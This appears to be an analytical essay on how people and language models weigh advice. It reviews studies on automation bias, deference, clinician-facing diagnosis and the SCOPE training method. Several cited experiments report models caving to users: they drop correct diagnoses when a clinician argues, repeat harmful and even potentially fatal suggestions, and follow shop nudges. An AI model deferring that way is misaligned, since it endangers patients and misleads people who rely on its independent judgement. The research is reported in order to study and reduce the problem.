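Human performance is an even worse guide if people's usual ways of judging a speaker fail when the speaker is an AI system. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) argues that they do. Listeners can consider who a person is, what they stand to gain and how often they have been right before. A confident manner is also informative, because people who are often confidently wrong lose their reputation. Developers, however, train language models towards responses that readers prefer, which makes the models' answers sound fluent and confident even when they are wrong, and no speaker's reputation depends on any particular answer.

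Hugo Mercier argued in 2020 that people are hard to deceive because they are good at judging sources. Kubsch accepts this for human conversation but thinks it does not carry over to AI. People's epistemic vigilance still works, but with AI the cues it relies on no longer indicate whether a claim is true.

Citations help somewhat because readers can check them. But an invented reference looks just like a real one. Kubsch cites an audit of research proposals that a leading model had drafted without grounding in the literature; 44.5% of their references were fabricated. The physicians who used CORA saw real passages, but some of these still seemed to support wrong answers.

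If Kubsch is right, experts' results with AI advice partly reflect habits better suited to human advisers than to AI. A model trained to copy those results could learn to trust confident prose too. The point about models extends Kubsch's argument, which is mostly theoretical and concerns people learning science. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this kind of vigilance directly, especially when the AI is confidently wrong.

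The argument also understates what people can find out about a model. Goldman suggests that an adviser's track record may be the best evidence available to a novice, and he considers smooth delivery an unreliable sign of expertise because a speaker can rehearse it. Testers can check a model on thousands of questions, far more than they could put to most human advisers. In practice, though, users rarely see how the model performed on questions like theirs.

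### Matching an ideal observer

An ideal observer has none of the habits that mislead people, and it is a fairer standard than requiring every answer to be correct. Kubsch would similarly say that someone who trusts a claim because it sounded confident has judged badly, even if the claim is true.

Philosophers disagree about how far someone should defer to an adviser who knows more. Linda Zagzebski defended a strong form of deference in her 2012 book. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, Baril explains that Zagzebski thinks I should treat people as authorities if I conscientiously judge that believing them will serve me better than working out the answer myself. On her view, their belief should then replace my own reasons rather than just be weighed alongside them.

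In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) traces the main argument for always following an authority to the philosopher Joseph Raz. The argument is that an authority has a better record than I do, so if I always follow it, I will make only as many mistakes as it does, but if I sometimes overrule it, I risk adding mistakes of my own.

This is right for judges who cannot tell which of their own answers are likely to be wrong, but judges often know something that the adviser does not, and they lose that information if they discard their own reasons. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief together with an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone. For example, if a judge who is right 80% of the time and an adviser who is right 90% of the time answer a two-option question independently and agree, they have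 a 97% chance of being right, compared with 90% for the adviser's answer alone.

Complete deference also gives no protection when a good adviser makes an absurd mistake. Jäger repeats Zagzebski's example of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Thomas Grundmann has suggested checks that require no expertise in the subject, such as asking whether other authorities disagree, whether the advice contradicts itself and whether it implies something false in another field. A model could make the same checks on advice it cannot assess directly.

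Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. He would believe a weather forecaster who predicts snow, but not one who predicts that it will rain eggplants. He argues that when an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence in your answer should equal the chance of being right that you would have given yourself before working on the question, if you had known the circumstances of the disagreement.

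If you and a friend are equally good at arithmetic and get different answers, you should normally think each of you is equally likely to be right. But if you are splitting the bill for a modest dinner, and your answer is $28 each while your friend's is $280, you can reasonably favour your own. Before doing the sum, you would have expected that if one answer looked absurd to you, it would be the wrong one.

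Elga also explains why it is wrong to give your own opinion extra weight. In his example, you and an equally good judge watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If you assume that you are 70% likely to be right each time you disagree, you will eventually become almost certain that you are the better judge, even though you have learned only that you disagree. Egocentric discounting involves much the same mistake, which is a reason not to copy the average person's use of advice.

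This target is difficult to apply mainly because the ideal observer needs to know how reliable the adviser is. Elga leaves that question aside as too large and too dependent on the subject. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the advisers' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, possible biases and track record. In a real application, developers may be able to measure the track record directly. But if no model comes close to the ideal observer, they can't use this target to judge whether a model is good enough to use.

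### Minimising expected harm

An ideal observer that aims only for accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but experts often do not. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, which discusses the same radiology research, gives the example of a physician who considers missing a diagnosis worse than treating a healthy patient. That judgment reflects the physician's preferences, and someone responsible for the public as a whole might weigh the two mistakes differently. A model that matches experts would adopt their preferences along with their skill.

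Jäger observes that people choose their authorities more carefully when their lives depend on the answer. Chanda and colleagues likewise think physicians make the more dangerous kind of error when they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. They object to judging systems by accuracy alone and cite a review in which more than 95% of 519 studies of language models in healthcare used accuracy as their main measure.

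An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Working alone, a judge gets 800 of 1,000 two-option questions right. An adviser whose errors are independent of the judge's then answers the same questions. Under policy A, the judge is cautious about advice, with a misled rate of 5% and a correction rate of 40%. Under policy B, the judge accepts advice more readily, with rates of 20% and 80%.

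If the adviser is right 90% of the time, it is wrong on 80 of the 800 questions the judge got right and right on 180 of the 200 the judge got wrong. Policy A loses 4 right answers and corrects 72 wrong ones, for a total of 868 right answers. Policy B loses 16 and corrects 144, for a total of 928.

If the adviser is right half the time, it gives wrong advice on 400 of the questions the judge had right and right advice on 100 of those the judge had wrong. Policy A then loses 20 right answers and corrects 40 wrong ones, while policy B loses 80 and corrects 80. At these rates, B gets more answers right than A only if the adviser is right more than 60% of the time.

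If each right answer lost counts ten times as much as each wrong answer corrected, then with the 90% adviser, policy A scores 72 − 40 = +32 and policy B scores 144 − 160 = −16. B scores higher only if a lost answer counts less than six times as much as a correction.

The table adds a judge who ignores all advice, one who always follows it, and one with the misled and correction rates of the physicians who used CORA.

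| Policy | Right answers, 90% adviser | Right answers, 50% adviser | Net benefit, 90% adviser, losses count ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all advice | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| A | 868 | 820 | +32 |
| B | 928 | 800 | −16 |
| Physicians' rates | 887 | 723 | −168 |
| Always follow advice | 900 | 500 | −620 |

When the adviser is good, policy A gets fewer answers right than the physicians' rates would, but it does better in the other two columns. Whether a model that follows policy A is "as good as a physician" depends on the adviser and on how serious each kind of error is. The physicians' rates came from different questions and a different adviser, so they are only an illustration here. People and well-designed models would also change how readily they accept advice if they knew the adviser was poor.

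The factor of ten is invented, and anyone using such a factor in practice would need to justify it. Both kinds of error leave the patient with a wrong final answer, so someone who cares only about outcomes might count them equally. One reason to count lost answers more heavily is that the patient would have received the right diagnosis if the physician had never seen the advice. Weighing the actual consequences of each error would be more precise. For example, changing a correct diagnosis of melanoma to nevus is usually more dangerous than changing a correct diagnosis of nevus to melanoma.

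The ideal observer is still useful because it gives the probability that the advice is right. If a lost answer counts k times as much as a correction, a judge should switch only when that probability exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 50% if the two count equally and about 91% if k is 10. When a judge who is 80% sure disagrees with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the chance that the adviser is right is 69%. The judge should therefore switch if the two count equally but keep the first answer if k is 10.

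### What a human baseline can do

A human baseline is most useful as a minimum standard. If a model does more harm than the experts it would replace, given the same questions and advice, there is a strong case against replacing them. Doing less harm than the experts is not enough to justify using the model, because of the risks of shared errors and repeated attempts to mislead it. The standard should apply to total harm, not to each rate separately. Otherwise policy A would fail because its 40% correction rate is below the physicians' 64.3%, even where lost answers do so much harm that A is the better choice.

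A human baseline can also help diagnose a model's weaknesses. If most experts reject a wrong suggestion that the model accepts, they probably noticed or knew something that the model missed. If the experts accept it too, the question may be too hard to answer from the material provided. If experts and the model tell good advice from bad equally well but accept advice at different rates, the model may need a different threshold for accepting advice rather than more skill.

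The right balance between the two errors depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how serious each error is, so a baseline cannot determine it. The people responsible for a particular use have to decide how serious each error is. Developers can make progress before that decision, because better discrimination helps however serious each error is. Policy B has a d′ of about 1.7, compared with 1.4 for policy A. In the signal-detection model, a judge who discriminates as well as B but is cautious enough to have A's misled rate of 5% would correct about 52% of its wrong answers. With the 90% adviser and lost answers counting ten times as much, that judge's net benefit would be about +53, compared with +32 for policy A.

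## Changing how the decision is made

Changing how a judge makes a decision is easier than retraining a model, and psychologists have tried many such changes on people. Most have an obvious counterpart for a model, since a prompt can ask for its answer before giving the advice, warn it about the adviser or let it reason for longer. But some may not help a model because they address human weaknesses it doesn't have, such as tiredness or pride. For example, a pause may help a tired radiologist, and a right of veto may help a proud forecaster accept a formula. A change is more likely to work for models too if it adds an independent check, such as an answer formed without the advice, because both people and models can use one.

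### Answering before the advice arrives

"Cognitive forcing" features make people think before they accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them, with 199 online participants across all conditions. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In one design, participants answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it.

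| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, and did not differ significantly from each other. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI, and the designs did not improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%, probably because the designs made people reject some right advice too.

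A model can also answer first, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that agree too readily. A doctor would ask for the model's list of diagnoses before entering their own. This does not protect the model once the doctor starts to argue. In one test by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o switched away from a correct diagnosis 97.0% of the time when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible first answer made Gemma less likely to switch, but it can also make a model less likely to accept a correction.

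It is safer to get the first answer in a separate session and compare the two answers outside the model. If they differ, a person or another program can check the evidence. This part of cognitive forcing also works for models because it preserves an independent answer, but the 30-second wait does not help because a model does no computation while it waits.

### Warnings and disclaimers

*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating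 it.

The table shows how often, on the logic questions, people adopted advice that differed from their first answer. The d′ values are calculated from these rates.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

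The figures for wrong advice include people whose first answer was also wrong, so they are not misled rates. The disclaimer was the only change that both raised the use of right advice and reduced the use of wrong advice. The evidence for it is weak because the improvement was barely significant (p = 0.04), it was one of many comparisons, and the groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

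In the jar task, the disclaimer did not reliably improve how well people chose when to rely on the advice. Leaving out the final number made people less likely to use advice. The share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People told good advice from bad about equally well with and without the number (d′ was about 0.3).

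Reminders attached to each recommendation may not work either. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 144 students carried out simulated flight tasks, alone or in pairs. An automated aid gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or map, which the students knew were always accurate. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor working in pairs reduced how many of the wrong instructions they followed.

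Students taught about automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Students who were only told that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not reliably fewer than with ordinary training. The lesson on automation bias did not reduce omission errors.

Warnings often change how readily a model accepts advice without improving its ability to tell good advice from bad. A model can treat a general warning as information about the adviser, but the warning doesn't identify which pieces of advice are wrong. This may be why the warning in Robinson and colleagues' study helped agents when the adviser was malicious and hurt them almost as much when the adviser was helpful.

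### When the clinician admits doubt

A statement of doubt worked better in Lopez and colleagues' study. They tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, counting different reasoning settings as separate variants. Each variant analysed every case 20 times in each of three conditions: alone, with an expert's reasoning and with misleading reasoning.

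The expert's reasoning listed possible diagnoses, including the right one, and suitable next steps. The misleading version left out the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them dangerous. The prompt told the model to analyse the case independently and not mimic the clinician.

On average, the models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with expert reasoning and 5.4 points less often with misleading reasoning. All 21 variants improved with expert reasoning, and 14 became significantly worse with misleading reasoning.

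The larger figure overstates the benefit to a clinician because it comes from cases where the expert's list already contained the right diagnosis. A model could improve its score in those cases by copying the diagnosis, which would tell the expert nothing new. Clinicians need the model most when they have missed the diagnosis, and its accuracy fell then.

The researchers then tried three prompts on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One described the clinician as inexperienced. Another added a statement before the clinician's reasoning, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning". The third combined the two. Misleading reasoning had lowered the models' scores by 10.4, 3.2 and 2.9 points respectively, and the statement of doubt recovered these losses in all three models. The same statement also appeared before the expert's reasoning, but it did not reduce the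 benefit of that reasoning.

One reason may be that the models could list several diagnoses, so they could keep their own answer and add the clinician's. But when the researchers counted only each model's top-ranked diagnosis, the prompts gave GPT-5 and Gemini little or no protection from misleading reasoning. For Claude, the statement of doubt raised accuracy from 35.9% to 43.0%, still slightly below its accuracy without any clinician's input.

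The prompts also reduced how often models repeated the clinician's harmful suggestions, but they worked least well on the most dangerous ones. Across the three models, the share of moderately harmful suggestions repeated in at least one run fell from 53.5% to 19.0%. For suggestions that could cause death, it fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. One prompt raised GPT-5's figure for these from 40.7% to 51.9%, but judging from the percentages, there were probably only 27 such suggestions, so the increase may be due to chance.

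Signalling doubt therefore works for models too, at least when they are listing possibilities. The nearest equivalents did less in people. Highlighting uncertain words did not significantly improve the balance between using right and wrong advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment, and showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the meal experiment. A clinician who is confident but mistaken will not express doubt, so the software might have to add a statement of doubt to every request, as the researchers did.

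Asking clinicians to give reasons has less predictable effects. When a clinician suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned the right one 45.7% of the time if the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% if not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). Requiring clinicians to give reasons could therefore protect one model but make another easier to mislead.

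### Keeping what most runs repeat

Lopez and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps a recommended next step only if it appears in more than half of a model's 20 runs. The nearest human equivalent is a panel of doctors. The table shows the share of the clinician's harmful suggestions that the models repeated, averaged over all 21 variants.

| Possible harm | In any of the 20 runs | In more than half | Reduction |
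|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 63% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 58% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 76% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 84% |

These reductions overstate the benefit compared with running a model once. A suggestion that appears in one of 20 runs counts fully in the first column, although a doctor who ran the model once would have only a 5% chance of seeing it.

The filter also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful suggestions and kept 73.1%. This loss resembles a fall in the correction rate, because the doctor misses good advice.

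A majority vote cannot remove an error that a model makes in most runs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still repeated about 30% of the potentially fatal suggestions after filtering. All 20 runs received the same misleading reasoning, so their agreement was not independent evidence. People can also mistake this kind of agreement for independent evidence, as Mishra and colleagues found with used-car prices. Including some runs without the clinician's reasoning would make the check more independent.

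### Considering the opposite

After seeing a suggested answer, people may think mainly of reasons why it could be right. Considering the opposite means deliberately looking for reasons why it could be wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this strategy in two experiments, one on how people judged new evidence about social issues and one on how they tested their impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

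In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by a suggested value after listing arguments against it. They explain that a suggested value brings to mind knowledge that fits it, and that looking for counterarguments brings conflicting knowledge to mind.

Asking a model to consider the opposite could plausibly work, because the text a model writes influences its later output. A list of objections gives it new material to use, whereas an instruction to be careful does not. The closest evidence is that models improved with Pradhan and Goley's statistical checklist, but a model asked only to consider the opposite would have to find the flaws itself.

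The method can fail if the judge considers only one side. Looking only for faults in the advice would probably reduce both the misled rate and the correction rate, while looking only for faults in the first answer would probably raise both. A language model can also write a convincing objection to a correct answer. It is better to ask for the strongest objection to each answer, then for a calculation or fact that could decide between them.

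### Accountability

People may check advice more carefully if they expect to justify their decision, but the evidence is mixed. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. A difference appeared only in a later analysis of pilots who said they felt accountable, and those pilots may have been more careful anyway.

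In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were held accountable for their performance. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, however, people who expected to justify their strategy took longer and did worse on their own task, though their AI partners did better.

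Telling a model that someone will review its answer does not give it a job or reputation to protect, so it might write a more careful-sounding justification without making a better decision. The justification may also hide the influence of advice. Although they were told to work independently, the models in Lopez and colleagues' study repeated at least three of the clinician's next steps in 53.8% of runs after seeing expert reasoning, compared with 20.3% without it. A doctor could easily mistake the repeated steps for a second opinion.

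Actually reviewing a decision is more useful than threatening to review it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. The documents behind each verdict were available on the same screen. Participants found these documents the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less often when the AI also explained its verdict in words. A reviewer should therefore see the evidence itself, since a fluent explanation may discourage people from checking it.

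### Letting people adjust an algorithm

The remedies so far mainly aim to stop people following bad advice, but letting people adjust an algorithm addresses their refusal to use good advice. In the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people forecast students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

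Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept all its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked. Participants given either option also made more accurate forecasts on average, because more of them used the model.

In a second experiment, with 816 people, participants seemed to want some control over the model's forecasts, but the amount hardly mattered. 47% of people accepted the forecasts when they could not change them, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively.

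This remedy makes people more willing to use an algorithm but doesn't help them tell which of its forecasts are wrong. It improved accuracy because the statistical model forecast better than most people did on their own. With a poor algorithm, it could make people less accurate.

A language model has no similar need to feel in control, so the reason the remedy works in people does not apply to it. The limit could still be useful. If a developer let a language model adjust a reliable forecasting tool's estimate by no more than 10 points, the model could not discard a good forecast. But the limit would also prevent large corrections, so if the tool's estimate were 40 points too high, the final answer would still be at least 30 points too high.

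### Taking more time

Extra time helps only if the judge uses it to check the advice. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment worked about as well as the other forcing designs, perhaps because people used the wait to form their own answer. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people spent the most time on advice that only implied an answer, but the disclaimer gave the best result on the logic questions and took little extra time.

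The closest equivalent for a model is to reason more before it answers. This made GPT-5 less likely to drop the right diagnosis after reading misleading reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent improvement as its reasoning budget increased. More reasoning also had a serious drawback when clinicians argued with a model about its chosen diagnosis. The table shows Lopez and colleagues' results, with d′ calculated from their rates.

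| Model | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses lost | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.3 |

With reasoning, both models gave up far fewer correct diagnoses, but they also accepted far fewer corrections. On these figures, their discrimination became worse. Part of this decline could come from the choice of cases, since the diagnoses a model still gets wrong after more reasoning are probably harder to correct.

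Suppose GPT-5 starts with the right diagnosis in 60% of cases, both with and without reasoning, and a clinician argues against every diagnosis, right or wrong. At the rates in the table, both versions would end with the right diagnosis in about 67% of cases. If the clinician argued mostly when the model was wrong, the version without reasoning would do better.

More reasoning can also change which cues influence a model. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,600 shopping agents built on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories in a simulated online grocery. The shop either preselected one product, said one had the highest customer satisfaction, or did neither. The researchers varied which product the shop favoured,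 so an agent that ignored the cue would choose the favoured product about half the time.

| Cue | Chose the favoured product without reasoning | With high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

These averages combine very different results from different models. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84% to 48%, about the rate expected by chance. It increased how often GPT-5.4-mini chose the product with the highest customer satisfaction from 91% to 99%. In an exploratory analysis, it was mostly the larger models that accepted fewer preselected products and mostly the smaller ones that followed customer satisfaction more often.

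Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirected the influence of these cues instead of making the agents more robust. But customer satisfaction may be a good reason to prefer a product, while preselection is no evidence of quality, so an agent that ignored preselection and used satisfaction scores could be showing better judgement. The experiment cannot settle this because neither product was the right answer. A fair test would need products of known quality, with satisfaction scores that are sometimes accurate and sometimes misleading.

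## Training for selective trust

Training is meant to help a person or a model handle advice better without warnings, pauses or other changes of procedure, which work only while someone applies them. People have mostly made modest gains from training, or gains limited to the kind of error they practised on. Language models can improve by a wide margin on the kind of question they train on, but it can be hard to tell whether a model has learned to select good advice or only to distrust advice in general.

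### Practice with an aid that fails

One approach is to let people see an automated aid fail before they have to depend on it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

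In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The gap probably narrowed because both groups had by then seen the aid fail.

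On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups. Practice with missed alarms had made students watch the system more closely while the aid was silent (19 requests for information a minute, compared with 14), but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier experiment, where students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely when the aid was silent. Training therefore has to include every kind of failure that people may meet at work.

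Checking was not always enough either. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that disproved it.

The experiment had only 23 usable participants. They took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. The paper also doesn't report whether the trained students rejected more of the aid's correct diagnoses. This matters because a few staged failures could easily make people too suspicious of a good aid. Bahner and colleagues cite studies in which a single failure sharply reduced people's trust in automation, and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that failures affect people more strongly than a period of reliable service does.

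Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". In Skitka's flight simulation, for example, the lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors but did not eliminate them.

### Feedback on advisers

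People can learn which advisers to trust if they find out the correct answers afterwards. If they don't, they can still use agreement as a clue. Suppose a judge is right with probability a on two-option questions, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree 62% of the time with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and 54% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time. Agreement is therefore a weak but real sign of accuracy. It becomes misleading when the adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the judge.

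In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) created advisers of this kind. In their second experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the task so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Each participant worked with four virtual advisers, one for each combination of accuracy (about 80% or 60%) and agreement with the participant (about 80% or 60%). Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

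Participants who heard the tone said they trusted the accurate advisers more. Without the tone, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed, and accuracy made no difference. Accurate advisers still influenced their answers somewhat more than inaccurate ones did, but this result was borderline.

One of the inaccurate advisers agreed with about 79% of a participant's right first answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so an ideal observer would have become slightly less confident after this adviser agreed. People without feedback could not learn this, so they risked the same error as Gor and colleagues' trivia teams, who often missed the right answer when an AI agent agreed with their wrong one. Feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it, because frequent agreement raised trust even among participants who heard the tone.

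### Courses, and learning from advice itself

The best evidence that training can have lasting effects comes from research on other biases. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in which people played one computer game or watched one video about biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The games reduced the biases by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both times. The games gave players practice and personal feedback, which may explain their larger effect.

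These tests did not measure how people respond to right and wrong advice. Taking a course on AI also does not guarantee good judgement. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken one, and flawed recommendations still led them to make fewer correct diagnoses.

Advice can also improve people's own judgment. In three experiments, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, found that people's unaided first estimates on new problems became more accurate after they received advice on earlier problems of the same type, particularly when that advice had been good. People did not need information about the adviser's accuracy to improve. Someone who knows more about the task has a better chance of noticing when advice is wrong, although making better estimates is not the same as trusting selectively. A language model gets no such lasting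 benefit from advice in a prompt, because reading a prompt doesn't change its parameters.

### How SCOPE builds its training data

Sun and colleagues designed their training method, SCOPE, to teach selective trust and not just resistance. They began with 5,000 questions that were not in MIST but came in the same four versions.

1. The model answers each question with no context and with misleading context.
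2. The researchers keep the questions that the model gets right alone and wrong when misled.
3. They save both responses in full, including the reasoning. The right one becomes the preferred response and the wrong one becomes the rejected response.
4. They attach this same pair of responses to all four versions of the question.
5. They train the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), drawing a quarter of the examples from each version.

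A question from MIST illustrates such a pair. A town is 200 km away, a car uses 6 litres of fuel per 100 km, and fuel costs $2 a litre. How much does the fuel for a round trip cost? Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, gave the right answer, $48, when it worked alone. When it was told that the official key gave 24, it answered $24, which is the cost of driving one way. The preferred response would be the working that leads to $48, and the rejected one the $24 response.

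When the model had no usable correct response of its own, the researchers gave it a private note to help it reach the right answer, then left the note out of the training prompt. They did this for 82 of the 1,393 questions used to train Qwen3-4B and 887 of the 2,360 used to train Llama-3.2-3B.

For a prompt z with preferred response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, the DPO loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+ \mid z)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r^- \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^- \mid z)}\right)$$

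Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which falls when the preferred response becomes more probable than it was originally, or the rejected one less probable.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response then becomes 20 times as probable as before and the rejected one becomes one-twentieth as probable, the loss falls to 0.44 with β at 0.1, the value Sun and colleagues used. As the gap between the two responses widens, each further change reduces the loss by less, so training pushes the model away from the original less strongly.

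SCOPE uses this standard loss and averages it over the four versions:

$$L_{\text{SCOPE}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(L_{\text{none}} + L_{\text{misleading}} + L_{\text{correct}} + L_{\text{irrelevant}}\right)$$

The versions with correct context make it costly to reject every suggestion, because there the suggested answer is the right one.

### What SCOPE achieved

Sun and colleagues compared SCOPE with several alternatives. The first was a prompt that warned the model about unreliable context, without any training. The second was supervised fine-tuning on SCOPE's prompts and preferred responses, without the rejected responses. The third used DPO on misleading prompts only. The fourth, self-distillation, trained the model on its own current output with diagnostic feedback. The table gives each model's misled rate on MIST and its accuracy with correct context.

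| Method | Qwen misled rate | Qwen, correct context | Llama misled rate | Llama, correct context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.0% | 98.1% | 31.5% | 78.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.3% | 96.5% | 21.6% | 77.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.4% | 96.7% | 20.4% | 73.5% |
| DPO, misleading prompts only | 19.1% | 95.4% | 23.3% | 56.4% |
| Self-distillation | 20.1% | 95.9% | 34.1% | 73.7% |
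| SCOPE | 16.3% | 98.1% | 20.6% | 80.0% |

SCOPE roughly halved Qwen's misled rate and cut Llama's by about a third, but the simple warning did almost as well on this measure. Each rate is uncertain by 1 to 2 points, so the gaps between SCOPE and the warning, 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama, are weak evidence that SCOPE makes a model harder to mislead than a warning does.

SCOPE's clearer advantage is that it did not reduce accuracy in the other conditions. If all context is either correct or misleading, the warning improves Llama's overall accuracy only when more than about 15% of the context is misleading, because it slightly reduces accuracy when the context is correct. The threshold is about 41% for supervised fine-tuning and about 71% for training only on misleading prompts. SCOPE improves Llama's accuracy whatever share of the context is misleading.

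After training only on misleading prompts, Llama answered 70.9% of questions correctly with no context but 56.4% with correct context. It seems to have learned to avoid the suggested answer even when that answer was right, since a model that had learned to ignore context would have scored about the same on both.

### Whether the models learned to select

Correct context raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.6 points before SCOPE and 3.1 points after it. For Llama, the gain went from 9.0 points to 8.0. Most of this decline occurred because both models had become more accurate without context and had less to gain. As a share of the questions that each model got wrong without context, the gain went from 65% to 62% for Qwen and from 30% to 29% for Llama. The models became better at rejecting wrong suggestions and used correct ones about as well as before.

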